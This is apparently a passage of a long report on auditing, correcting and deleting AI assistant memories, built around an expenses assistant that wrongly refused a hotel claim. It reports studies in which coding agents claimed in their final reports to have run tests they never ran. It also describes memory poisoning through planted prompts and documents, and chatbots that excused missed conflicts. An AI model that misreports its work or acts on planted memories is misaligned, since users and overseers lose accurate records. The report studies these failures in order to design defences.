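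Saving the assistant's own account when it finishes a task does not solve the problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and agents mentioned about one action in eleven on average. Such shortening is understandable, but some agents also reported work that was not in the log. One reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The researchers suggest that interfaces flag any claimed result that has no matching check in the log. For D-107, that means building answers from the retrieved items and actions before turning to the model's stated reason.

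### What each question needs

A tool that can list past events may still be unable to explain them. Ana's questions need different data:

| Type | Ana's question | Data needed | Can D-107 answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | What did the assistant do with my claim? | Request, output and actions | Yes |
| When | Had it seen my correction? | Times of the decision and of each item version | Yes, together with M-12's history |
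| Why | Why did it refuse? | Full context, rule, stated reason, and links between them | Partly |
| Why not | Why didn't it ask the host? | Options considered, attempts blocked, and the rules that blocked them | No, because it lists no alternatives |
| What if | Would it have paid if the note had said "flight only"? | The saved context and a new run | No |

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes logs, which list events in order, from *execution graphs*, which link each event to those it depended on. A log may show that the assistant retrieved M-12 and then refused the claim, but not whether the refusal depended on M-12. Software can try to reconstruct these links later, as *AgentTrails* (2026) does for tool-using agents. However, *AgentTrails* notes that the field has no benchmark of correct links for checking the results.

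Even a complete graph may leave out the purpose of an action. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks the same network component in two investigations, once because it is working through the system layer by layer and once because it has noticed a clue in an error message. The paper argues that later analysis of the saved state generally cannot recover this difference, so the agent should record its intent in a fixed format as it acts. This would help an investigator compare cases, but an answer should mark the recorded intent as "inferred", like the stated reason in D-107.

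Answering "why not" questions requires records of actions that were not carried out. *Pollard* (2026) describes software that checks each proposed action before running it and records both refused and completed actions. If the assistant had tried to email Ana's host and a privacy rule had blocked it, the answer could name that rule. If it had never tried, the answer should be that the record contains no attempt, not an invented reason such as "It decided that an email was unnecessary."

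### Why "what if" needs a new run

D-107 records what happened with the wrong note in the context. It has no entry for the same claim with the right note, because the assistant never processed that version. A model can predict the outcome from the policy, but getting evidence requires running the claim again with the right note.

For a single answer, the company can use a removal test or replace one note with another. An agent that takes many steps is harder to test, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a procedure for agents in simulated environments. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and confirms that every result matches the original exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the *original* action from the same point, as a placebo, because the agent might succeed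 on a second attempt even without the change. The estimated effect is:

effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with the new action and in 9 of 20 placebo runs with the old one, the change gets credit for only a 15-percentage-point increase in the success rate. Without the placebo runs, someone might credit the change with all 12 successes.

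*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes checking the record before anyone attempts a replay. It looks for:

- the exact model version;
- the full context, including memory and descriptions of tools;
- the random seed or sampling settings, or known limits on how much results vary;
- what any monitoring software could see;
- permissions and policies;
- enough detail to recreate the environment and the effects of tools.

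The check rates a replay as possible, degraded or impossible and lists what is missing. D-107 has no field for sampling settings, so the company should add one. The interface could then tell Ana, before she waits for a result, that the company can only approximate a re-run.

Commercial models can give different results even with identical settings, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the original action. A later review of such methods, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), points out that *Causal Agent Replay* does not report this figure for its own tests. If the assistant refuses only 11 of 20 unchanged copies of Ana's claim, the interface should show her that number beside the result for the corrected note.

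The company also has to keep simulated decisions apart from real ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that saves each replay as a new record linked to its source. An approval in a replay of D-107 should have its own identifier and the label "simulation", or someone may later read it as a promise to pay. The test needs a fake mailbox so that Ana doesn't receive 20 more refusals.

### Letting people replay a run themselves

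*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a replay tool for teams of agents that send each other messages. The tool saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can return to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. Each attempt appears in a new column beside the original. The saved state is deliberately approximate. For an agent that browses the web, it includes the page address and scroll position but not everything happening inside the browser.

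The researchers tested AGDebugger on two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. Six people looked for errors in both runs, using the full tool for one run and a version that could not rewind for the other. Their descriptions of the errors were equally good with either version, though five of the six preferred the full tool. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Eight other people then tried to steer a failed run to the correct answer. Two succeeded within 30 minutes, but the group still rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5.

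These results suggest that people find replay useful for exploring a failure, but they don't show that it leads people to the right explanation. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently without it. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating each edit several times, as in a removal test.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter, 2026) tested a more recent debugger with 12 participants. The debugger presents a run as a conversation between the model, the agent program and its tools. Participants' scores for interpreting runs rose only from 64 to 67 per cent. They also became better at finding bugs, from a starting point of 17 per cent. Reading the raw log is hard for models too. *AgentGUI* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in such logs, so giving a model the whole log along with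 Ana's question is unlikely to be enough.

### Finding the right event

Before software can quote a record, it must find the right one, which can be difficult in a long history. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) approaches this problem for household robots by arranging a robot's log as a tree. The lowest level holds raw data such as camera images and joint positions. Higher levels describe objects, events and goals, and a language model summarises these repeatedly until one entry covers the whole history. To answer a question, a model starts with that entry and opens the branches that look relevant, down to individual images if necessary.

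In a simulated home, with the true objects and actions supplied, the system answered 48 per cent of questions correctly when the history had five episodes and 34 per cent when it had 100, spanning almost two months. The tree kept the average below 24,000 *tokens* (words or word fragments) per question, whatever the length of the history. Giving a model the whole log as text took more than a million tokens at 50 episodes, and at 100 the log no longer fitted in the context.

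The researchers also tested ARMAR-7, a real humanoid robot, with 30 questions about 3.3 hours of activity recorded over two months. The best version of the system answered 43 per cent correctly and 70 per cent at least partly correctly. Of 20 faulty answers they examined from another version, 19 involved a failure to find the right information. In one case, the question was about the last time the robot had picked up the milk, but the model opened a different occasion. Seven of the 20 also involved problems in building the tree, such as summaries as vague as "performed various actions".

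Those tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may search better. However, in *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) still attributed most of a successor system's failures to retrieval. That system deletes old details and leaves a placeholder with the time range they covered, which serves much the same purpose as LEDGER's tombstones.

An expenses system can avoid much of this searching. If Ana opens the refused claim and presses "Ask about this decision", the software already has the identifier D-107. It needs to search only when she asks a broader question, such as "Why do you keep refusing my hotels?"

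### Failures to test for

Testers can create a set of past decisions with known answers and ask about them. To check whether the tool finds the wrong episode, they could add a second refused hotel claim from April and ask about "the hotel in March". The answer must give the identifier D-107. If they ask only about "my hotel claim", the tool should show both dates and let Ana choose.

Similar cases can also show whether the tool merges two decisions. Suppose the assistant refused the April claim because it had no receipt. An answer that attributes D-107 to both the host's payment and the missing receipt combines facts from two decisions into one that never happened. Requiring an identifier beside every recorded fact lets readers see the mixture, and ordinary code can flag an answer about one decision that draws on two.

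Testers can check whether the tool invents reasons by removing the stated reason and the rule from a copy of D-107, then asking why the decision was made. The correct answer is that the record gives no reason. They should ask several times because a model's explanations can vary between runs on the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). They should also ask about complete records, since a tool that always answers "the record does not show this" would pass the first test but be useless.

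To test whether the tool simply agrees with the questioner, testers need to ask a leading question, such as "You refused it because I forgot the receipt, didn't you?" *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) has a design they could adapt. Each of 15 models chose between two responses, and the researchers then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. In comparison conditions, they named the model's real choice and either pressed it to reconsider or applied no pressure. For D-107, testers could compare the false suggestion about the receipt with a neutral question and with an accurate suggestion about the host. They need the accurate suggestion to detect a tool that rejects every suggestion, which would be no better than accepting them all.

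A model may also defend an earlier decision because it appears to be the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that answer labelled as its own. Seeing the answer made no significant difference when it was labelled as another model's. Testers can therefore present D-107 once as "your decision" and once as "a decision by the expenses system". If the model defends the refusal only with the first wording, the company should use the second.

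## Approve new items and correct wrong ones

Ana never asked the assistant to remember who was paying for her travel. The software saved M-12 on its own after she mentioned her flight. Two studies of donated chat histories suggest that most of ChatGPT's saved memories were also saved without the user asking.

### Who writes to memory

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's older saved memories. Eighty people, mostly in the United States and Europe, donated data they had requested under the European Union's data protection law, and 65 of them had entries. The researchers found that the user's message just before the save asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something in 84 cases, or 4 per cent. They attributed the other 96 per cent of saves to ChatGPT.

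They detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "store". The search would miss a message like "From now on, answer in Italian", even though the user clearly wants the instruction to last. The trigger words given in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The search could also wrongly count "Which store sells this?" as a request. The 4 per cent is therefore rough, but even if the true share were five times as high, ChatGPT would still have started about 80 per cent of the saves.

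Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same split among 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan: 95.36 per cent of 7,051 memory updates were made without a request. They identified requests with a word list in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. The list accepted near-matches to allow for typing errors, but it could still miss implied requests. OpenAI's help pages stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request, but Zaman and Hoque object that the same pages assured users that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered.

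The accuracy of these automatic entries is harder to judge. Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent were directly grounded in what the user had said. That figure measures how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's full history, including memories ChatGPT had saved earlier. A long history contains most of the words in any short sentence, so M-12 would probably score well despite being wrong. When the researchers compared entries with only the message that triggered the save, the overlap fell to 47 per cent.

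They also had a language model judge whether each entry followed from the person's history. It rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana, which the judge considered weakly supported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. The judge might also have missed the error in M-12, since "trip" looks like a reasonable paraphrase of "flight", even though the difference matters when someone claims for a hotel.

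Zaman and Hoque describe a similar change in health notes, where a question about a passing symptom became an entry about a "persistent dry cough". They don't count how often this happened, but the example shows why people need to see a new item's wording as well as its topic.

### Save silently, notify or ask first

Software can save an item silently, save it and display a notice, or wait for the user's approval.

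| Method | What Ana has to do | If she does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent saving | Find the memory screen and read it | The item stays | She may never know that it exists |
| Notice after saving | Read one line and undo the save if it is wrong | The item stays | She may miss the notice while doing something else |
| Approval before saving | Read the item and accept, edit or reject it | The software discards the item | She may accept without reading |

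ChatGPT has displayed a "memory updated" notice, but Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that it did not appear after every save. They propose a line in the chat showing what the software saved, with buttons to undo or edit the save. They have not tested this design with users.

The donated histories suggest that people who mainly chat would seldom need to approve new items. Among people who had any, the histories contain about 32 entries per person in the first study and nine updates per person in the second. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take about five minutes in the first study and a minute and a half in the second, spread over the person's whole history. Coding agents save much more. At the same speed, the developer who found over a thousand lines in Codex's memory would have needed nearly three hours to approve them one by one.

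Speed is not the only problem, because people tend to stop reading prompts that they nearly always accept. Even an attentive Ana might approve M-12. She knows what she meant, and "The host paid for Ana's trip" looks close enough. The prompt should therefore show her message and the proposed note together:

- **Your message:** "The host is paying for my flight."
- **Proposed note:** "The host paid for Ana's **trip**."

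Ordinary code can highlight "trip" because the word does not appear in her message. It would also highlight many harmless rewordings, so it should ignore differences in tense and names.

An approval also affects who seems responsible for the item. If Ana accepts M-12 and the assistant later refuses her claim, the finance department can say she confirmed the note. The store should still list the model as the author. It should also record exactly what Ana saw when she approved the note, because approving the note on its own is weaker evidence of agreement than approving it with the comparison above.

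Approval is also difficult because software usually writes to memory at a different time from the conversation, as Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) points out. A background process may compile notes overnight, when nobody is there to approve them. It can hold them until Ana's next visit, but by then she may have forgotten the conversation, so each note needs a link to its source. The assistant shouldn't use a note in any decision about her until she approves it.

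A company can use different methods for different items. It could notify Ana when the assistant saves her preferred date format, but ask her before saving an item that could lead to a refusal, applies to all her work, or comes from someone else's text. MemoSync requires approval for every item, which is stricter than most people would want for date formats.

### Items that somebody else planted

Assistants read web pages, emails and shared documents as well as their users' messages. If the software doesn't keep these sources apart, a sentence from a stranger can enter memory as though the user had said it.

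Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the risk before the current products existed, in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*. They gave BlenderBot 2, an open-source chatbot from Facebook, 150 messages that each contained a false statement, and it stored the falsehood in 114 cases (76 per cent). When later asked about the topic, the chatbot was 328 per cent more likely to repeat the falsehood as fact if it had stored it. BlenderBot 2 is much weaker than current assistants, so these rates don't apply to them, but they store and reuse notes in a similar way.

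By 2026 companies were using the practice commercially. Microsoft researchers found over 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that tried to make assistants remember those companies favourably. The companies had hidden the prompts behind web buttons that offered to summarise a page. In the FORGETMENOT audit, facts from pasted documents also reached Copilot's memory screen.

Before saving new memories in its Microsoft 365 products, Microsoft screens them for hidden instructions and removes any it finds. It also designed its Copilot assistant to check each explicit memory write against what the user intended. Such filters help against text containing orders to the assistant, but they are less useful against ordinary false statements. Suppose Ana opens a conference brochure that contains the sentence "Hosts cover accommodation for all speakers." This sentence is not an instruction and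 would not look malicious, but it could cause the same refusal as M-12. Atkins and colleagues similarly warn that a misinformation filter catches only falsehoods that someone has already identified.

A provenance label helps here even if nobody recognises the falsehood. The software could save the brochure's sentence with the label "from a document Ana opened; not confirmed". Ordinary code could then prevent the assistant from using unconfirmed outside text as grounds for a refusal. Microsoft recommends enforcing limits on memory outside the model in this way.

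If Ana pastes the brochure into her message, the software may label her as the source, so it should label pasted text separately. Summarising can also remove the label. If S-3 combines the brochure with Ana's own statements, it should carry the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise, the brochure's claim would look like hers after a single round of summarising.

When Ana is asked to approve an item about her trip, she can object that she never said it. But she may not know whether it is true, for example if it concerns what the host has agreed to pay. The prompt therefore needs a "not sure" button that keeps the item labelled as unconfirmed, because some people will guess if they can only answer "yes" or "no".

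If a planted item gets through, investigators need to find it and anything it affected. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory changes in the organisation's audit log. Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from its source to its influence on later answers, so the log may not do this yet.

### Correct M-12 in six steps

On 20 March, Ana opens M-12 and sees the word "trip". She can correct it in a few seconds, but the correction will protect her next claim only if the software does more than change the word.

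1. Ana changes the text to "The host paid for Ana's flight only." The editor displays her message of 2 March beside it and asks whether the old note was always wrong or has since become outdated. She chooses "always wrong".
2. The software keeps the old wording as version 1.
3. It searches for items that list version 1 as a parent and finds S-3. It then searches for anything built on S-3, and continues until it finds nothing new.
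4. It marks S-3 for rebuilding and withholds it from the assistant until the new version is ready.
5. It checks the rest of the store for items that conflict with the new wording but don't descend from M-12.
6. It re-runs a test request as a simulation.

In step 4, the software should rebuild S-3 from the original messages and corrected items. Asking a model to edit the old summary takes less computation, but the model may fix one sentence and leave the same mistake in another. While S-3 is withheld, the assistant also loses the true information in it. For a summary of one person's travel, that loss is better than another wrong refusal.

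The test needs two claims. Ana's hotel claim should now succeed, but a claim for her flight should still fail, because the host did pay for that. These invented results show why. The assistant processed each claim 20 times with each set of notes:

| Notes in the context | Hotel claim refused | Flight claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old M-12 and old S-3 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Corrected M-12 and old S-3 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
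| Old S-3 only | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Corrected M-12 and rebuilt S-3 | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The middle two rows show what happens when the software changes only M-12. If the assistant retrieves both notes, it reads in M-12 that the host paid only for the flight and in S-3 that the host paid for the trip, and it refuses the hotel claim about half the time. If it retrieves only S-3, Ana's correction has no effect. The memory screen would show the right wording for M-12 in both cases, so she could reasonably think she had fixed the problem.

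The flight column is a check for overcorrection. If refusals in that column had also fallen to two of 20, the assistant might have learned to approve any travel claim from Ana, and testing only the hotel claim would have made the correction look successful.

Even a complete correction may not last, because a system that compiles its memory from past chats could reread the message of 2 March and produce the word "trip" again. The software should attach Ana's correction to that message, so that any later process that reads the message also reads the correction. A tester can check this by forcing a full rebuild and then looking at M-12.

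### Track what depends on what

Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on step 3 since at least the 1970s, when Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the *truth maintenance system*, which records the justifications for a program's beliefs and updates the beliefs when something changes. He later described the general idea as tracking what a system has computed from what, so that it can trace the consequences of a change.

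Each belief in such a system is either *in*, meaning that the program currently accepts it, or *out*. A justification has two lists of other beliefs, and the rules are:

- a justification is valid if everything on its first list is in and everything on its second list is out;
- a belief is in if it has at least one valid justification.

Suppose S-3 contains three sentences, and the software recorded the support for each one:

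| Sentence in S-3 | Support | After Ana's correction |
|---|---|---|
| "The host paid for Ana's March trip." | M-12, version 1 | Out, because its only support is gone |
| "The host paid Ana's air fare." | M-12, version 1; the airline's receipt | In, because the receipt still supports it |
| "The event lasted two days." | The invitation | In, because nothing it relies on has changed |

Because the software recorded support for each sentence, it can withdraw one and keep the other two. If it had recorded only that S-3 as a whole came from M-12, it would have to withhold all three.

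The second list in a justification is for beliefs that depend on something being absent. Suppose the assistant approves Ana's taxi claim because it finds no note saying that the host paid for taxis. If such a note arrives a week later, the approval loses its support. An index of retrieved items would not lead anyone back to the taxi claim, because there was no note to retrieve when the assistant approved it. The software would have to record "no note about a host paying for taxis" as a reason for the approval. Doing this for every possible absence is impractical, but a company could do it for the few exceptions named in its expenses policy.

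Doyle's method works best when a program derives its conclusions by explicit rules. A language model writing a summary can blend several sources, add its own assumption, and cite only one source. Following the recorded links can then miss some of the sentences that the mistake affected. Dependency tracking is still useful because following links takes little compute and, unlike a model's prediction of what a change affects, gives the same result every time.

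The correction removes the support for D-107, so the software should put that decision on a list for a person to review and tell Ana that it has done so. It should not revise decisions in the same way as beliefs, because automatically reversing the refusal would pay out money based on an edit that nobody has checked.

### Find conflicts that no link connects

Links cannot reveal a conflict between items with different origins. Suppose the store also has a note from Ana's calendar that reads "March event: all-inclusive." The note shares no parent and almost no words with M-12. A checker has to know that "all-inclusive" usually covers a hotel to see the conflict.

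*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts when someone adds or changes a note. In one example, a student's financial assistant receives a new note that the student is excited about buying cryptocurrency. The tool flags an older note that the student admires the investor Warren Buffett, because Buffett avoids cryptocurrency, a fact supplied by the underlying model. This may not be a real conflict, since people can admire an investor and ignore his advice. The tool therefore marks clear conflicts in red and uncertain ones in pink, and gives a reason for each.

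The tool first links notes that mention the same people, things or ideas, and uses these links to rank the notes by their likely relevance to the change. A language model then labels each selected note as a direct conflict, an ambiguous conflict or no conflict. Because the search is separate from the judgement, a user can check which notes the tool considered before it rewrites anything.

Users in early trials of the interface considered a missed conflict far worse than a false alarm, which they could dismiss at a glance. Vaithilingam and colleagues therefore designed the tool to favour *recall*, the share of real conflicts it finds, over *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct. On four test sets, its recall was 1.6 times that of a method that gave the model the whole list at once, and 2.2 times that of a method that asked the model to make the replacements directly. The whole-list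 method's precision was 1.6 times the tool's. The test lists had 30 to 65 entries, so the results may not hold for a store with thousands.

The researchers then asked 12 people to add new information to two lists of 30 notes, using *Semantic Commit* for one and ChatGPT's Canvas for the other. Canvas lets a user edit a document directly or ask the chatbot to edit it. When using *Semantic Commit*, six participants always checked for conflicts before letting the tool propose edits. Vaithilingam and colleagues call this *impact analysis* and recommend it for agent interfaces in general. In Ana's case, the button would list S-3 and the calendar note before she committed to the new wording of M-12.

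| Measure | *Semantic Commit* | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a task | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Average edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Average edits that the participant triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
| Three-part tasks with one part unfinished | 5 | 4 |

*Semantic Commit* required people to confirm changes by hand, which helps explain why they took about 38 per cent longer. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase. Nine of the 12 participants said the tool gave them more control, but one participant found the confirmations excessive when there were few conflicts.

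Nine participants said *Semantic Commit* was better at finding conflicts, but the study does not show that the notes ended up more accurate. The researchers did not score the finished lists against a correct version, so the extra edits may have fixed real problems or made unnecessary changes.

*Semantic Commit* gives good evidence that people trust a conflict checker too much when it flags nothing. In nine of the 18 cases where Canvas found no conflicts, participants accepted the result without further checks. Five people using *Semantic Commit* skipped parts of the list that it had not marked. Most participants had said they would not trust an AI's changes without checking them. A conflict checker should therefore avoid a green tick or an unqualified "no conflicts". A line such as "No conflicts found in the 30 notes checked; this check misses some" is less satisfying but more accurate.

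### Edit the note or tell the assistant

Ana could skip the memory screen and type, "The host only paid for my flight, so please fix your notes." This is easier because she doesn't have to find M-12 or know it exists. She can also explain the mistake in her own words, which may help the model find related notes.

However, the model might answer "Thanks, I've corrected that" and then use the right information only until the chat ends. Or it might save a new note and leave M-12 in place. When Vaithilingam and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, Claude Code's quick command for adding a memory appended the new instruction to the end of the file, so an older instruction that contradicted it would have stayed.

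A model may also change too much. Participants in the *Semantic Commit* study mostly gave Canvas instructions for the whole document, and in eight instances it replaced or heavily altered the contents. The researchers had to tell those participants to restore an earlier version. In another case, a participant pointed out a conflict that Canvas had missed, and the chatbot argued that it wasn't one. "It is giving me an excuse," the participant said. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a user still can't tell from a polite reply what has changed in the store.

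Direct editing avoids these problems for the item on the screen. Ana sees the exact words before and after, and the software shows her anything else that changes. But she can only fix what she finds. If she corrects M-12 by hand in a plain text file, no program will search for S-3.

A good interface can combine the two. Ana describes the mistake in the chat, the model searches for the notes involved, and the software shows the proposed edits for her to accept or change. Once she confirms them, ordinary code writes a receipt based on what the database actually did: "M-12 changed. S-3 withheld until it has been rebuilt. Decision D-107 has not changed." The last sentence is there to remind her that the refusal still stands.

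### When the correction is wrong

Ana might also change M-12 to "The host paid for nothing." She could be mistaken, or trying to claim money for a flight that cost her nothing. If the assistant accepts every correction, anyone who can edit a note can get their own expenses approved.

The software can settle many of these cases by checking the original source. Ana wrote on 2 March that the host was paying for her flight. Changing "trip" to "flight only" makes the note match her message more closely, so the software can accept that edit immediately. "The host paid for nothing" contradicts her message, so the software should ask her for an explanation or evidence, such as an email in which the host withdraws the offer. An honest correction can also contradict the source, as it would if Ana had written "trip" by mistake on 2 March, so the request for evidence should not read like an accusation.

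How much authority a user should have also depends on the kind of item:

| Kind of item | Example | What Ana's edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Ana wants her refunds in one monthly payment." | Take effect immediately |
| Fact that affects a payment | "The host paid for Ana's flight only." | Take effect if the source supports it; otherwise wait for a check |
| Statement about someone else | "Ben approved Ana's travel." | Notify Ben or ask him to confirm |
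| Company rule | "The company does not pay costs that a host has covered." | Go to the policy's owner as a suggestion |

While a correction waits for a check, the store should keep both versions and record who wrote each, as the tutoring program Mr Collins did when it and a learner disagreed. The assistant should pass any claim that depends on the disputed fact to the finance officer instead of approving or refusing it. Ana is still without the 420 euros while she waits, so the company needs a deadline for the check. Otherwise, it could avoid paying by leaving the correction in a queue.

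The officer should not treat the timing of an edit as proof of dishonesty. Ana corrected M-12 soon after a refusal, but people often look at stored notes only when something has gone wrong. The officer would learn more from a pattern across many claims, for example if her corrections repeatedly contradicted her own earlier messages and always increased what the company owed her.

A mistaken correction can also hurt the person who makes it. If Ana wrongly changes the note to "The host paid for the flight and hotel", the company saves money and nobody in the finance department has a reason to object. The software should check this edit against her message as carefully as one that would cost the company 420 euros.

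## Delete information or keep it from being stored

Suppose in April Ana files a claim late and explains to the assistant that she spent a week in hospital in February. The software saves this as item M-31: "Ana was in hospital in February." The note is accurate, so she has nothing to correct, but she wants the assistant to forget it. She could ask for that in several ways, some of which leave the information stored.

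### Five ways to forget

Ana might tell the assistant not to mention the hospital, turn memory off, delete M-31, delete the chat in which she brought it up, or remove every copy along with anything the software derived from it. These are easy to confuse, because after any of them the assistant may simply stop talking about the hospital. OpenAI's current help page shows how much they differ in ChatGPT:

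| Action | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turn memory off | Stops ordinary personalisation from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that item to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log of the deleted item for up to 30 days |
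| Delete the source chat | Removes that conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it, and copies in other chats, files or apps |
| Remove every copy | Clears the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, and files, and disconnects apps | Possibly logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days; some copies until the deletion takes effect |

ChatGPT offers more than one way to turn memory off. The option "Delete and turn off memory" also erases the information shown in the summary, but keeps the chats. Some accounts have a separate switch for chat history. Turning it off schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but does not delete saved memories.

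For the fifth action, the user has to search each place by hand. Disconnecting Gmail, for example, stops future access to the mailbox but doesn't delete chats that already quoted an email. If the company has recorded provenance, its software could do much of this work for Ana by listing M-31, her original message and any summary built on M-31, then deleting them together and giving her a dated receipt: "Removed from memory on 14 April. Logs may keep a copy until 14 May."

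### Storing, using and mentioning

The first action in the table is the weakest and the most ambiguous. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions (chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play), eight of them specifically about memory. Two participants described companions that remembered correctly but used the memory badly. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days before. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder not to have anything cold.

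Guo and colleagues conclude that keeping information, letting it influence an answer and mentioning it require separate permissions. An assistant could keep M-31 and never mention the hospital, yet still steer Ana away from long trips because of it. In their view, a ban on mentioning a topic should not count as permission to use it silently.

ChatGPT's control blurs the distinction between not mentioning information and not using it. Under one heading about not mentioning things, OpenAI offers the button and also suggests telling ChatGPT not to *use* the information. A user who presses the button can't tell whether the information still shapes the answers. Separate "Don't mention" and "Don't use" switches would make the choice clear. Ordinary code should enforce "Don't use" by keeping the item out of the context.

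Guo and colleagues instead wrote a long prompt, Reconsider, instructing the model to check whether each memory is still true, whether the user permits its use, and whether it would help at this moment. The model should then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, state it, or ask first. A question like "May I bring up your hospital stay?" already reveals the memory, so the prompt requires the model to ask without revealing the content.

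A model can easily mention something while trying not to. In one test case, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. Without the new prompt, a model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the user of both.

Across 80 invented scenarios and five models, two language-model judges preferred the Reconsider answers to those from a brief prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. Part of that lead probably came from general advice about conversation. On two of the models, when the comparison prompt included the same advice, the margins were 5.6 and 7.5 points. The interviews are good evidence that the three permissions differ, but companion users did not rate the answers, so it is still unclear whether people would prefer the new behaviour.

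### Facts that came back after deletion

Even a user who deletes everything the screens offer may not get rid of the information. In the FORGETMENOT audit, Jarin and colleagues cleared both the chat history and the long-term memory of their test accounts, waited 48 hours, and then asked about the planted facts again. They asked directly ("Do you remember my...?") and indirectly, by requesting tasks that needed the fact, giving the assistant a sentence to complete, or claiming that the matter was urgent. The table shows the percentage of answers that still disclosed the correct fact:

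| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct | Ordinary chats, indirect | Pasted text, direct | Pasted text, indirect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 6.4 | 28.3 | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

All five assistants disclosed something. ChatGPT still produced details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, an approved work visa and an estrangement from parents. Claude disclosed the least, but it had also stored the fewest facts.

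Copilot's results give the best evidence of what might have gone wrong. With the chats deleted but the memory kept, direct questions recovered facts from ordinary chats in 24.8 per cent of answers. Clearing the memory as well lowered this only to 23.8 per cent. For facts from pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", the same step cut the rate from 33.3 to 1.9 per cent. Copilot's memory screen had listed many of the pasted facts and none of the ordinary ones. The simplest explanation is that "delete all" cleared what the screen listed but missed information stored elsewhere, although the audit could not confirm this without access to Copilot's internals.

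The audit's overall results may have other explanations. Forty-eight hours is short if a company allows itself up to 30 days to delete some information, so some of the facts that came back may still have been awaiting deletion. Gemini's figures also come from accounts without a "delete all" option. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, which can't be ruled out because the audit included no accounts that had never received the facts. For example, Replika disclosed mental health facts from ordinary chats in about 69 per cent of answers after deletion, but a companion chatbot might suggest anxiety or depression to many of its users.

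### Compare with a model that never saw the exchange

It is hard to say what successful forgetting looks like without comparing it to an account that was never told the information. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, made this comparison in an experiment on the working memory of one conversation in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. As Gemma processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for each small piece. When it generates a reply, it compares the current text with the stored keys to select which values to use.

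Ramesh added a gate that weights these stored pairs, and recorded which exchange each pair came from. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its pairs and recalculates the gate for the rest. This doesn't change the model's trained parameters. It also doesn't remove the visible transcript or any copies in logs, which someone has to delete separately.

The edit succeeds completely if, for any question:

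answer from the edited memory = answer from a memory built without the exchange

Ramesh got the right-hand side by running the model again on the conversation without the exchange. The two sides can differ because Gemma computed the later pairs while the deleted exchange was still in the conversation. If Ana mentions the hospital and then asks about a trip to Lisbon, the numbers stored for the Lisbon question may depend partly on what she said about the hospital. Removing the hospital pairs doesn't change those numbers, but running the model again recomputes them without the hospital exchange.

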